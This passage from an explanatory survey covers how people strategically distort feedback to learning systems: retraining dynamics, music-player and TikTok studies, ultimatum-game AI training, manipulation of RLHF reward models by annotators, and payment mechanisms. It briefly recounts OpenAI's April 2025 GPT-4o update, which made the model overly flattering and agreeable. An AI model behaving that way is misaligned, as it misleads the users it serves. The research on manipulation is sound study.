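Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to separate the two parts of the average. He calls the part that does not depend on the model, here 2, a *stable signal*. Three consecutive estimates are enough to find it. The service's estimate moves from 10 to 7 and then to 5.5. The second step is half the first, so the average report includes half the previous estimate. Subtracting half of 10 from 7 leaves 2. This works before the estimates have settled, but only if nothing else changes between retrainings.

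Hardt also considers systems whose influence is too strong for the original theorem. If the average report were 2 plus one and a half times the estimate, an estimate starting at 0 would rise to 2, 5 and 9.5 and soon reach the top of the scale. A penalty on large estimates can prevent this. If the penalty halves every new estimate, the estimates approach 4 again. That level depends on the penalty, so it is a poor measure of how much people like jazz. But if the service scores several genres and influences all of them equally strongly, the penalty preserves the ranking of their stable signals.

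A genre with a weaker stable signal can rank higher if the system's estimate influences its reports more. Suppose a service promotes jazz more heavily than folk, so that jazz reports equal a stable signal of 2 plus half the current jazz estimate, while folk reports equal a stable signal of 2.5 plus only a fifth of the current folk estimate. Without a penalty, the estimates settle at 4 for jazz and about 3.1 for folk. The service therefore ranks jazz higher, even if no early exaggeration remains.

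How quickly a push fades also depends on which data developers keep. Suppose they keep every batch of reports, including the first, which averaged 10, and use the mean of all the batches each time they retrain. After ten retrainings, 34% of the push remains and the estimate is 6.0. After a hundred, 11% remains. If they used only the latest batch, about a thousandth would remain after ten. Hardt derives the same slow decline for language models trained on a growing pool of human text and text from earlier models.

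### A push that lasts

In a second service, the average report is 2 when the estimate is below 5, and 8 otherwise. Perhaps the service opens a jazz section when the estimate reaches 5, and many people discover there that they like jazz. Both 2 and 8 are stable, meaning that an estimate that reaches either value stays there. An estimate that starts at 4.9 moves to 2, while one that starts at 5 moves to 8.

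Suppose that the first ten users would all honestly report 2. If three of them report 10 instead, the average is 4.4 and the next retraining removes the distortion entirely. If four do, the average is 5.2, and from then on people report 8 without further encouragement. With a thousand users, 375 would have to report 10. The required fraction is the same, but a handful of people is enough only while the service is small. Unlike herding among people, this can happen without anyone seeing another person's report.

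The theorem does not apply here because the reports jump at 5, so their sensitivity has no limit. Such jumps occur in practice wherever a decision depends on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students are much more likely to graduate if their predicted chance of graduating falls below the cutoff for extra help.

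An early push can last even without a jump. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, describe a model that predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, where the actual chance rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the prediction does. Both 0 and 1 are stable. With their curve, retraining from a prediction of 0.22 leads to 0, and retraining from 0.24 leads to 1. They call such outcomes competing echo chambers and study which starting points lead to each.

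An early distortion can therefore last when the system has several stable points, which requires people to respond strongly to small changes in the system somewhere between those points. It can also last if the system stops learning, as the greedy music player did when it dropped folk.

Learning can also stop gradually. In Hardt's account of language models, developers train each new model on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model. Each round removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the share of fresh text. If that share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the error shrinks toward zero. If it falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half the initial error is never removed, even though every round includes some fresh text.

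### When retraining never settles

If reports change sharply in response to the system's estimate, the estimate can also alternate endlessly. Suppose people resist the service, so that the average report is 8 when the estimate is below 5, and 2 otherwise. Retraining from 0 then gives estimates of 8, 2, 8, 2 and so on. An early distortion can at most change which value comes first.

If the service averages all past reports instead, its estimate settles close to 5. But reports keep switching between 8 and 2, so the estimate is wrong by about 3 every time. Farina and Perdomo prove that this outcome is still stable in a weaker sense. No single fixed model would have done much better on the same data than a model picked at random from those a no-regret learner has used, and the difference shrinks to zero over time. The result holds however people respond to the models, so it covers cases where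 no single stable model exists or where one would be very hard to compute.

This guarantee can hold even if the effect of an early distortion lasts. The service that opened a jazz section would satisfy it by staying at either 2 or 8 forever.

Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, find a similar alternation among lenders whose applicants choose where to apply. Rejected applicants go elsewhere and disappear from the lender's new data. If the lender trains only on current applicants, it may lose its evidence for rejecting the others, approve them again, and get them back. Shekhtman and Dean prove that including past observations in the training data can stop this cycle for certain error measures, if some model can classify everyone correctly. This creates a conflict for a designer worried about misreporting, because old data also made an early exaggeration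 last much longer in the pooled jazz service.

### People who respond to older models

The original theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people's habits make this doubtful. Someone who learned to skip jazz because an earlier version of a service played too much of it may keep skipping it after developers fix the problem.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. A stable outcome is now a pair, a model and a distribution of reports, neither of which changes if the other stays the same. Their condition for convergence is stricter:

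ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

With squared error, ε must be below 1/2 instead of below 1. For example, suppose the average report is 1 plus 0.6 times the current estimate. Retraining then moves the estimate toward 2.5. If the average report also includes 0.6 times the previous round's average, which equals the current estimate, it becomes 1 plus 1.2 times the current estimate. Starting from 1, the estimates are then 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing until they reach the top of the scale.

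Habits can also delay recovery without preventing it. In the first jazz service, suppose only a fifth of the reports in each round respond to the current estimate, while the rest repeat the previous round's distribution. If both the estimate and the earlier reports start at 10, the next three estimates are 9.4, 8.9 and 8.4, compared with 7, 5.5 and 4.75 without habits. About 35% of the push remains after ten retrainings, slightly more than when developers kept all the old data.

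People who understand a new model sooner may benefit while others catch up. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants who adapted to the lender's latest model, the one before it, or the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. When the lender waited for all three groups to catch up before retraining, the difference was 2.09%. The groups' results later converged whether or not the lender waited.

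An early distortion can also change who stays to report. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) analyses a population whose mix of groups shifts with how accurately a model serves each group. If early exaggeration makes a music service better for jazz fans and worse for folk fans, the folk fans may leave. Later reports would then come from a population with fewer folk fans, even if every report were honest.

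People also don't always see the model that makes the decisions. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) analyse institutions that disclose one model and use another, such as an airline that advertises one set of prices on comparison sites and charges different ones on its own site. They prove that an institution can do better this way than by using the model it discloses. The mismatch can also make an early distortion last. If the first jazz service kept displaying an estimate of 10 while it retrained a hidden one, people would keep responding to the 10, and the hidden estimate would stay at 7 instead of falling to 4.

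### Who adjusts to whom

In all of these models, people react to a system without planning for how it will react to them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people's responses change instead of modelling their goals. Someone who misreports to influence later recommendations does have a goal, and her best response depends on how soon the system will change.

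Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study this difference in speed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can adapt their emails to it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they do better to choose emails that will still get through after it has retrained. The slower side in effect moves first, because the faster side has time to find its best response before the slower side moves again. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the difference in speed is large enough and both sides learn well, they reach the Stackelberg outcome in which the slower side leads, whichever side that is.

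Some ride-sharing drivers log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, then log back on. This works only because the algorithm reacts quickly.

Moving first does not necessarily hurt the learner. Suppose a clinic predicts each patient's need by asking how far it is above or below average and multiplying her answer by a weight. Every patient wants a high prediction and can add up to 2 to her honest answer. Honest answers have a variance of 1 and are right on average.

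If the clinic sets the weight first and keeps it fixed, patients add the full 2 whenever the weight is positive. The best weight for the clinic is then 0.2, so exaggeration raises each prediction by 0.4. If the clinic instead refits the weight quickly after patients change their answers, an exaggeration of x leads to a weight of 1/(1 + x²). Patients then do best by adding only 1, which gives a weight of 0.5 and raises each prediction by 0.5. The clinic also does better, with a mean squared error of 0.5 instead of 0.8, apart from unavoidable noise.

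This example assumes the clinic can only multiply. If it could also subtract a constant, it would remove an exaggeration that everyone shares. Zrnic and colleagues also found cases where the order made no difference.

Quick retraining therefore removes an early distortion sooner if the system has a single stable point, but it also lets people treat the system's reaction as predictable. The patients' exaggeration does not fade, because they repeat it every time.

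A learner that anticipates people's responses can take the lead. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) compares employers who repeatedly adjust their hiring standard to the current workforce with employers who account for how workers will train in response. If the employers who only adjust settle on a policy, it is a stable one in which neither side leads. Those who anticipate choose the performatively optimal policy, which is the best one for them once workers have responded. In a simple labour market, anticipation benefits employers and produces a more skilled workforce. In simulations of a more detailed market, employers still gained, but workers were worse off overall.

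Zrnic and colleagues model a whole population as taking a single combined action, so under their result the users of a shared system have the lead only if they act together, as the drivers did. A personal learner has only one user, so she has the lead without coordinating with anyone when her music player updates after every song.

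## Do people really distort their feedback to steer a system?

None of these models shows how people actually behave when they know a system is learning from them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and colleagues built a music player and varied only what they told listeners about it.

### Ten minutes with a music player

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened to music for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player picked songs at random, whatever the participant did, so differences between groups had to come from what the researchers had told each group.

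At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half were told that the researchers wanted to find out what music people in general like. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use Spotify. Before the second, the researchers split each half into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no new information.

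In the second session, people who believed that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed that listening time mattered. The table compares both groups with people who got no new information. It also compares people who were promised recommendations with people who were not.

| Change in the second session | Likes and dislikes matter | Listening time matters | Recommendations will follow |
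|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | not significant | not significant | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | not significant | not significant | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | not significant | not significant | about a fifth shorter |

The description of the algorithm affected whether people rated songs at all. Among those with no new information, 15% rated one song or none, compared with 4% of people who believed that ratings mattered and 23% of people who believed that listening time mattered. The promise of recommendations mostly affected people who were already active. It raised the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%, but hardly changed the share who rated one or none. It also had a larger effect on people who use services like Spotify more than once a week (4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for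 everyone else), which makes sense if people steer more when they have more to gain.

People expecting recommendations gave more ratings partly because they skipped sooner and so heard more songs in five minutes. The share of songs they rated did not rise significantly. Cen and colleagues suggest that they hurried through songs to give the algorithm more feedback. That would mean they were thinking ahead, since they gave up time with songs they enjoyed, but it doesn't mean that they rated any song differently.

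### Were they just being helpful?

Participants in experiments often do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation for their results. First, each participant heard only one version of the study's purpose, and nothing in the promise of recommendations indicated which behaviour the researchers were tracking, yet the promise changed every kind of behaviour they measured. Second, people changed behaviour that wasn't mentioned in their instructions. For example, those told about listening time used likes less. Third, the promise affected age groups differently, with younger participants mainly skipping faster and older ones mainly rating more songs.

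The first reason is the strongest, though the two versions differed in other ways besides whether recommendations would follow. Someone who thinks she is testing a new music tool may click around more than someone helping to survey public taste. That could also explain the extra clicks on "pause" and "back".

The other two reasons are weaker. A participant who only wants to help will stop rating songs once she hears that the algorithm uses other data. People who believed that ratings mattered also varied their listening times less, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Of the age differences, only the one in fast skips was significant, and older and younger people might have different ideas of what a helpful participant does.

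A further difficulty is that Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction between learning that ratings count and expecting recommendations. If people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, learning that ratings count should matter most to those who expect recommendations. But people who expected none responded to this about as strongly. Some may have been following habits from Spotify, where feedback does affect what they hear next, and others may have wanted to help the researchers. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable interaction.

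The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people adapt their feedback to what they believe about the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they do so to get better recommendations.

### More ratings are not false ratings

Cen and colleagues counted likes and dislikes together and did not separately measure what each participant enjoyed. Suppose a listener enjoys six of the ten songs she hears. She might press "like" six times if she thinks it matters and only twice if she thinks it doesn't. Every press is honest in both cases, but a music player that treats unrated songs as ones she is indifferent to would infer different tastes. The platform's data can therefore be misleading even when nobody misreports.

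Some participants said they had misreported their preferences. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song in the study that they hated, because they love the band and punk in general. The rating was false about the song but helped the algorithm learn their broader taste, much as making one paperclip and one staple helped the robot. Another participant sometimes doesn't give a thumbs-up to a song they like, so that similar artists don't fill their feed. A third clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike and "dislike" on ones they enjoy, to be "purposefully unpredictable".

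The researchers also asked all participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. The question included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to agree. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so 47% is a very rough estimate.

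Surveys can also miss changes that people don't notice. Participants who said they had not changed their behaviour between sessions still rated more songs when they believed ratings mattered, and fewer when they believed listening time did. If they were unaware of the change, it is doubtful that they chose their ratings for their later effects, which the definition of a misreport requires.

### What TikTok users say they do

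Haupt and colleagues relied entirely on what people said about themselves. In December 2022 and January 2023, they surveyed 100 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, with about half between 40 and 69.

Nearly 60% of respondents described something they do to shape their feeds. However, the survey question was "Which actions do you take to curate the content" in the feed, which assumes that everyone does something. Most of the actions were also compatible with honesty. For example, 21% made sure to watch the kinds of videos they wanted more of, and 17% used explicit feedback such as likes and follows. Someone who watches cooking videos because she enjoys them and wants more is giving the system accurate information.

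A few respondents described sending false signals. When their feed gets too dark, one presses "like" on animal videos and comedy that they don't enjoy. Another watches videos in the "correct" category to the end, whether or not they are interesting.

The survey also asked what people would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. Fifty-nine would change nothing, 14 of them because they didn't want less personalised videos. Nine would watch things they now avoid so as not to clog their feeds. These nine are the clearest cases of people hiding an interest to steer their feeds. Another ten would watch things they don't want to be associated with, but embarrassment could explain that even if TikTok never learned from what they watched.

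In another question, respondents had to imagine that they wanted more sports and choose between a beard-cutting tutorial, a song performance and a makeup tutorial. Most chose the beard tutorial. More than half explained their choices in this and similar questions by saying which videos are typically for men or for women. Someone who watches a beard tutorial may therefore be trying to get more sports, though the survey forced people to choose among videos that had little to do with sports.

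Later surveys also suggest that steering is common. In the 2025 survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, most of the 100 respondents said they had acted strategically to influence their recommendations. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites earlier research in which TikTok users followed accounts and shared videos to make their feeds match their identities. We can't tell from these surveys how much of the feedback on a platform is false.

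### Giving up money to train an AI

Better evidence that people will accept a loss to influence a learner comes from the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analysed how 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers told about half the participants that an AI would learn from their answers and that they would play against it in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but treated offers of $4 to $6 no differently.

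Both groups received the same range of offers, so the untold group provides a benchmark for how people respond when no system is learning from them, which the music experiment lacked. But participants gave up very little by rejecting offers. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $2 offer therefore cost less than half a cent on average. The bonus in the later session would be 15%, so teaching the AI to make better offers could easily have earned participants more than they lost.

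In a second experiment, people also rejected unfair offers more often when only others would face the AI, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same pattern across five experiments.

The participants may have wanted the AI to treat other people fairly, or they may not have been thinking ahead. Kool says in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that nobody asked participants about their motives and that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In the 2023 experiment, a webcam icon reminded people in every round that an AI was learning from them, which could also have made them feel watched.

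In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool reversed the incentive. Some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make later. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible from her own later proposals should accept low offers, because she keeps the money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers from her. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation. But a participant who wanted the AI to reject unfair offers on principle would have done the same, so the result is stronger evidence against selfish planning than against planning in general.

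Knowing that an AI is learning may not be enough to change behaviour. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments in which some people chose whether to contribute training data and whether to read how an AI would use it. Most agreed to contribute, but most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had no greater effect than a short one. People who choose to read the explanation may differ from those who don't, so reading may not have caused the difference. Still, if most users of commercial systems also skip the explanations, these experiments probably overstate how much people distort their everyday feedback.

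### Early feedback and late feedback

Neither the music experiment nor the TikTok survey tests whether people distort their early reports more than their later ones. The music experiment took place in a single sitting, and participants got recommendations only at the end. The TikTok survey asked about people's habits in general. To test for this difference, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and compare how they responded to similar items early and late. The ultimatum-game experiments also provide little evidence about how people behave with a chatbot that remembers them or an assistant that adapts to one person over a long period.

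In their 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited people back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. If they had done so only to influence the AI, they should have stopped. The researchers think the behaviour had become a habit. In the models, people distort less as their reports lose influence, but a habit formed early could keep them distorting their reports long after doing so stops being useful.

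Recommenders can also prolong a temporary change in behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign. The campaign changed what users did while it ran, and they remained more engaged after it ended. According to the study, this was mainly because the recommender had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. Someone who misreports early is counting on the same process, in which a recommender keeps acting on behaviour that has stopped. However, the experiment doesn't measure how often users misreport, because the platform prompted the change.

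## Does the problem arise when language models are trained on human feedback?

Developers of language models commonly train them on people's comparisons of answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers use many such labels to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between two scores means that annotators pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Researchers call the resulting way of answering the language model's *policy*.

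Developers can do this once, with a fixed set of answers, or repeat it. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) points out that in practice developers update models repeatedly, partly on earlier models' outputs. If the updated model also writes the next pairs of answers, early labels affect later questions. Suppose the first annotators mark down jokes. The new model rarely jokes, so later annotators who like jokes get few chances to say so.

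### When annotators disagree

A reward model is usually trained on everyone's labels pooled together, without information about who gave them. An and Du cite a finding by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that this implicitly ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every comparison it wins. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can give annotators a reason to misreport.

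Suppose five annotators each compare a concise answer, a detailed answer and an off-topic one, two at a time. Three of them prefer the concise answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer, and all five rank the off-topic answer last. If all five are honest, the concise answer wins 8 comparisons, the detailed one 7 and the off-topic one none.

Now the two annotators who prefer the detailed answer claim that the off-topic answer is better than the concise one. The concise answer wins only 6 comparisons, and the detailed one comes first with 7. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the reward model's scores follow the same order. The developers then promote the detailed answer, although three of the five annotators still say they prefer the concise one.

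### One annotator against ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues model such incentives formally. They assume that an annotator values an answer by adding up its features, such as accuracy and humour, each multiplied by a personal weight. A strategic annotator labels answers as though her weights were different. Training is strategyproof if she can never expect this to produce a better policy, judged by her true weights, whatever labels the other annotators give.

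They examine two methods designed for annotators who disagree. Both estimate each person's weights separately, and one then maximises everyone's total satisfaction. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about humour. The first answer scores 0.5 on both, while the second scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on humour. With honest labels, the first answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator labels as though she disliked humour as much as she values accuracy, the two opinions on humour cancel out. The second answer then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, which raises her own satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75.

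The other method maximises the satisfaction of whoever is worst off. An annotator can manipulate it by pretending she would be worst off under the answer she wants to avoid.

The damage can be much greater than in the accuracy example. Suppose ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 1, an eleventh gives humour a weight of 1, and nobody cares about bullet points. The method accepts weights of up to 10. One answer scores 0.990 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. The other scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on humour and 0.995 on bullet points. With honest labels, the first answer has a total value of 9.9 and the second has 0.1. If the eleventh annotator labels as though she gave bullet points a weight of 10, the second answer appears to be worth 9.95, and the method chooses it. She gains 0.1, while the value to each of the other ten falls from 0.990 to 0.

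This follows the worst-case example that Kleine Buening and colleagues use to prove that a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. The annotator needs an answer that combines something she wants with a feature nobody cares about, and she must be able to express a much stronger preference than the others actually have.

### What truthfulness costs

Making the training strategyproof can be just as bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction in some situation. With ten annotators, that is at most a tenth, and collecting more labels does not raise the limit.

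Their proof treats each possible answer as a candidate in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the method can choose among more than two answers, it has to follow one fixed annotator. Suppose there are ten annotators, and the one it follows values her favourite answer at 1 and her second choice at nearly 1. The other nine value her favourite at almost nothing and her second choice at 1. The method picks her favourite, for a total value of about 1, when her second choice would have given nearly 10.

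Picking an annotator at random is also strategyproof, but it has the same problem. If all ten annotators have different favourites but share a second choice that each values almost as much, a random annotator's favourite pleases only one person, when the second choice would have pleased everyone.

The theorem allows annotators to have any preferences at all. In the shared office, the median avoided a similar obstacle because everyone's preferences were single-peaked. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a comparable restriction and propose a method called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a person's labels most probable). It works as follows:

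1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her labels, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately, and find every combination of medians that the margins of error allow.
3. Judge each policy by the combination that makes it look worst, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

In the bullet-point example, the median weight on bullet points stays at zero whatever the eleventh annotator does.

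The guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding humour without losing accuracy. Only the sign of the median weight on each feature then matters. Someone who wants more humour can't gain by claiming to want less, and exaggerating has no effect because her weight is already positive. With perfect estimates, the method is exactly strategyproof. With *n* labels per annotator and *d* features, the most she can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many labels halve the limit. The limit is also higher if her labels reveal little about some of the policies that the model might adopt.

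The guarantee on the quality of the policy is more demanding. The shortfall from the best policy is at most about

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the labels cover the best policy. Halving both terms takes four times as many annotators and 64 times as many labels from each.

The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average as more annotators join. This happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of annotators give humour a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so humour would increase total satisfaction. But the median is −0.1, so the method removes humour however many annotators the developers recruit.

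### Sounding more certain

The two methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulate both track individual annotators. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can also manipulate ordinary training on pooled feedback by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency. Suppose two annotators repeatedly compare formal and casual answers, and each supplies half of the labels. The first slightly prefers formal answers and picks them 60% of the time. The second strongly prefers casual answers and picks them 88% of the time. The second annotator's preference is about five times as strong as the first's, according to the formula. A model trained on the pooled labels will give formal answers 36% of the time.

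If the first annotator picks the formal answer every time, that share rises to 56%. If the second responds by always picking the casual answer, it falls to 50%, and the model has no information about which annotator cares more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator always gains by answering as though her preferences were stronger. A little more exaggeration would always help, so no amount is best.

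It is not obvious that the first annotator is misreporting, since she now always picks the kind of answer she prefers. If her impression really changes from one pair to the next, she misreports each time she overrides it to influence the model. But if she understands the question as asking which style she prefers overall, her consistent labels are honest, and the formula overestimates how much she cares. (Some labels may reflect no settled preference at all.)

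Completely consistent annotators can't exaggerate their preferences, because they already choose their preferred answer every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof when all annotators are this consistent, if their preferences depend on a weighted sum of features and the training prompts resemble those the model will face in use. In a single comparison, the model gives each answer as often as annotators chose it, so a false label only makes an annotator's preferred answer less common. When annotators are less consistent, the scope for exaggeration still shrinks quickly as their preferences get stronger. Someone who honestly picks one answer 88% of the time can raise that figure by 12 percentage points, while someone with a score gap of 5 already picks her preferred answer 99.3% of the time and can add only 0.7 points.

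Pooling also limits how much one person can influence the model. An annotator who supplies one label in eleven can change how often the model gives an answer by at most 9 percentage points, far less than the bullet-point annotator did. This assumes that the model gives answers in proportion to the labels. If developers instead train it always to give the higher-scoring answer, a 9-point shift can still change which answer it gives when the scores are close.

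If annotators label consistently and each supplies the same share of labels on every prompt, the model behaves on average as though it picked an annotator at random and gave the answer she prefers. Its answers therefore don't reflect how much people care. The loss can be enormous if a small group feels strongly and the majority leans slightly the other way. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses when they applied the random rule to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They took those choices as sincere, so the data can't show how many annotators exaggerate.

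### An owner and a public

Falahati and colleagues ask what happens if training continues forever. Their model has two participants: an Owner, who stands for the developer, and a Public, who stands for all the users together. Each round has four steps:

1. The Owner samples the model's outputs and selects some, favouring those it rates highly.
2. The next model learns from this selection.
3. The Public samples the new model's outputs and shares or upvotes the ones it rates highly.
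4. These outputs join the dataset.

They conclude that if the Owner and the Public have any favourites in common, only those survive. Otherwise, only those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best survive. If several outputs tie by this standard, they keep their proportions from the first model, so an output that was three times as common as another stays three times as common.

They also claim that the process is strategyproof for both participants. If their other results hold, this follows because the Owner always gets one of its favourites and the Public gets its best choice from a set it cannot change.

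The claim assumes that tastes never change, that each new model exactly reproduces the outputs selected for it, and that both participants care only about the final outcome. Under the last assumption, a misreport that improved only the first thousand rounds would not benefit either of them. The simulations, including one with the language model GPT-2, don't test the claim about incentives, because both participants select according to their true preferences.

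Truthful reporting might be best for the Public as a single participant, but individual users within it can do better by lying. Suppose the Owner is equally happy with concise, detailed and off-topic answers, so the Public's combined ratings decide. Five users have the same preferences as the five annotators above and give their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points. If all five rate honestly, the concise answer wins by 8 to 7. If the two users who prefer the detailed answer instead give the concise answer 0 points and the off-topic one 1, the detailed answer wins by 7 to 6.

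Changing options create a reason to misreport early. Suppose a developer asks 17 users to vote for brief, medium or long answers, trains the next model to produce only the two most popular kinds, and then asks the users to choose between those. Their preferences are as follows:

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Brief | Medium | Long |
| 5 | Medium | Brief | Long |
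| 4 | Long | Medium | Brief |

If everyone is honest, long answers drop out after the first round, and medium then beats brief by 9 to 8. But if two of the eight users who want brief answers vote for long ones in the first round, brief and long get 6 votes each and medium gets 5. Medium drops out, the two users vote honestly in the second round, and brief beats long by 13 to 4. They get what they want by first voting for the kind of answer they like least.

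Even with only two participants, the claim depends on how the Public's choices affect the next model. In the idealised equations Falahati and colleagues analyse, each new model reproduces the Owner's selection, and the Public's choices are only added to the dataset. If each round instead began with the outputs the Public kept, then with large samples the output with the highest sum of the two ratings would eventually displace the others.

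For example, the Owner might rate short answers 1, medium ones 0.8 and long ones 0, while the Public rates them 0, 0.8 and 1. Medium answers win with a total of 1.6. If the Public falsely rates long answers 2, those win instead, and the Public gets an outcome it values at 1 instead of 0.8. The Owner has the same reason to exaggerate. Falahati and colleagues leave larger numbers of participants and changing preferences to future work.

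### Influence without intent

These results show when annotators or users could gain by misreporting, but not how often they do it. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might misreport to promote narratives they favour. To have this motive, annotators must care how the finished model behaves and expect their few labels among millions to affect it.

Users' ratings can change a widely used model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. The episode is not evidence that users were trying to steer the model, since someone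 who presses thumbs-up because she enjoys a compliment is giving an honest report.

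## Can payments make truthful reporting best in every round?

People who misreport to a shared system usually pay nothing for what others lose because of their influence. *Dynamic mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies what happens if they do pay. In its standard model, each person reports private information in every round, and that information may change between rounds. A designer commits in advance to one rule that turns the reports so far into a decision and another that turns them into payments.

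*Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon, 2021) splits dynamic incentive compatibility over two rounds into two conditions. In round two, the truth must be the best report whatever the person reported in round one. In round one, the truth must be the best report when both rounds are counted together.

### Why designers can simply ask

A designer could use bids, menus or questionnaires, and people might answer any of them strategically. The *dynamic revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to study them all. Whatever people end up doing under one set of rules, another set produces the same results by asking them for their private information in each round and making honesty their best answer. In their survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) credit this version of the principle to Roger Myerson.

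To see why it holds, suppose Ana's best plan under some menu is to ask for less than she wants. The designer could give her a program that takes her true preference and carries out that plan for her. She has no reason to lie to the program, because it already does what she would have done herself.

This argument assumes that the designer can commit to limits on how Ana's report is used. Under the original menu, the designer saw only her understated request. Now she has to enter her true preference into the designer's system, and will do so only if she is sure that nobody will use it for anything else, such as raising her price next month. The principle also doesn't guarantee that a good set of rules exists, because asking directly can't achieve a result that no other rules can achieve.

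### One choice for two rounds

Ana and Ben share an AI assistant that can write in style X or style Y, and the style they set lasts for two rounds. Ana values X at $3 a round, Ben values Y at $2 a round, and each values the other's style at $0.

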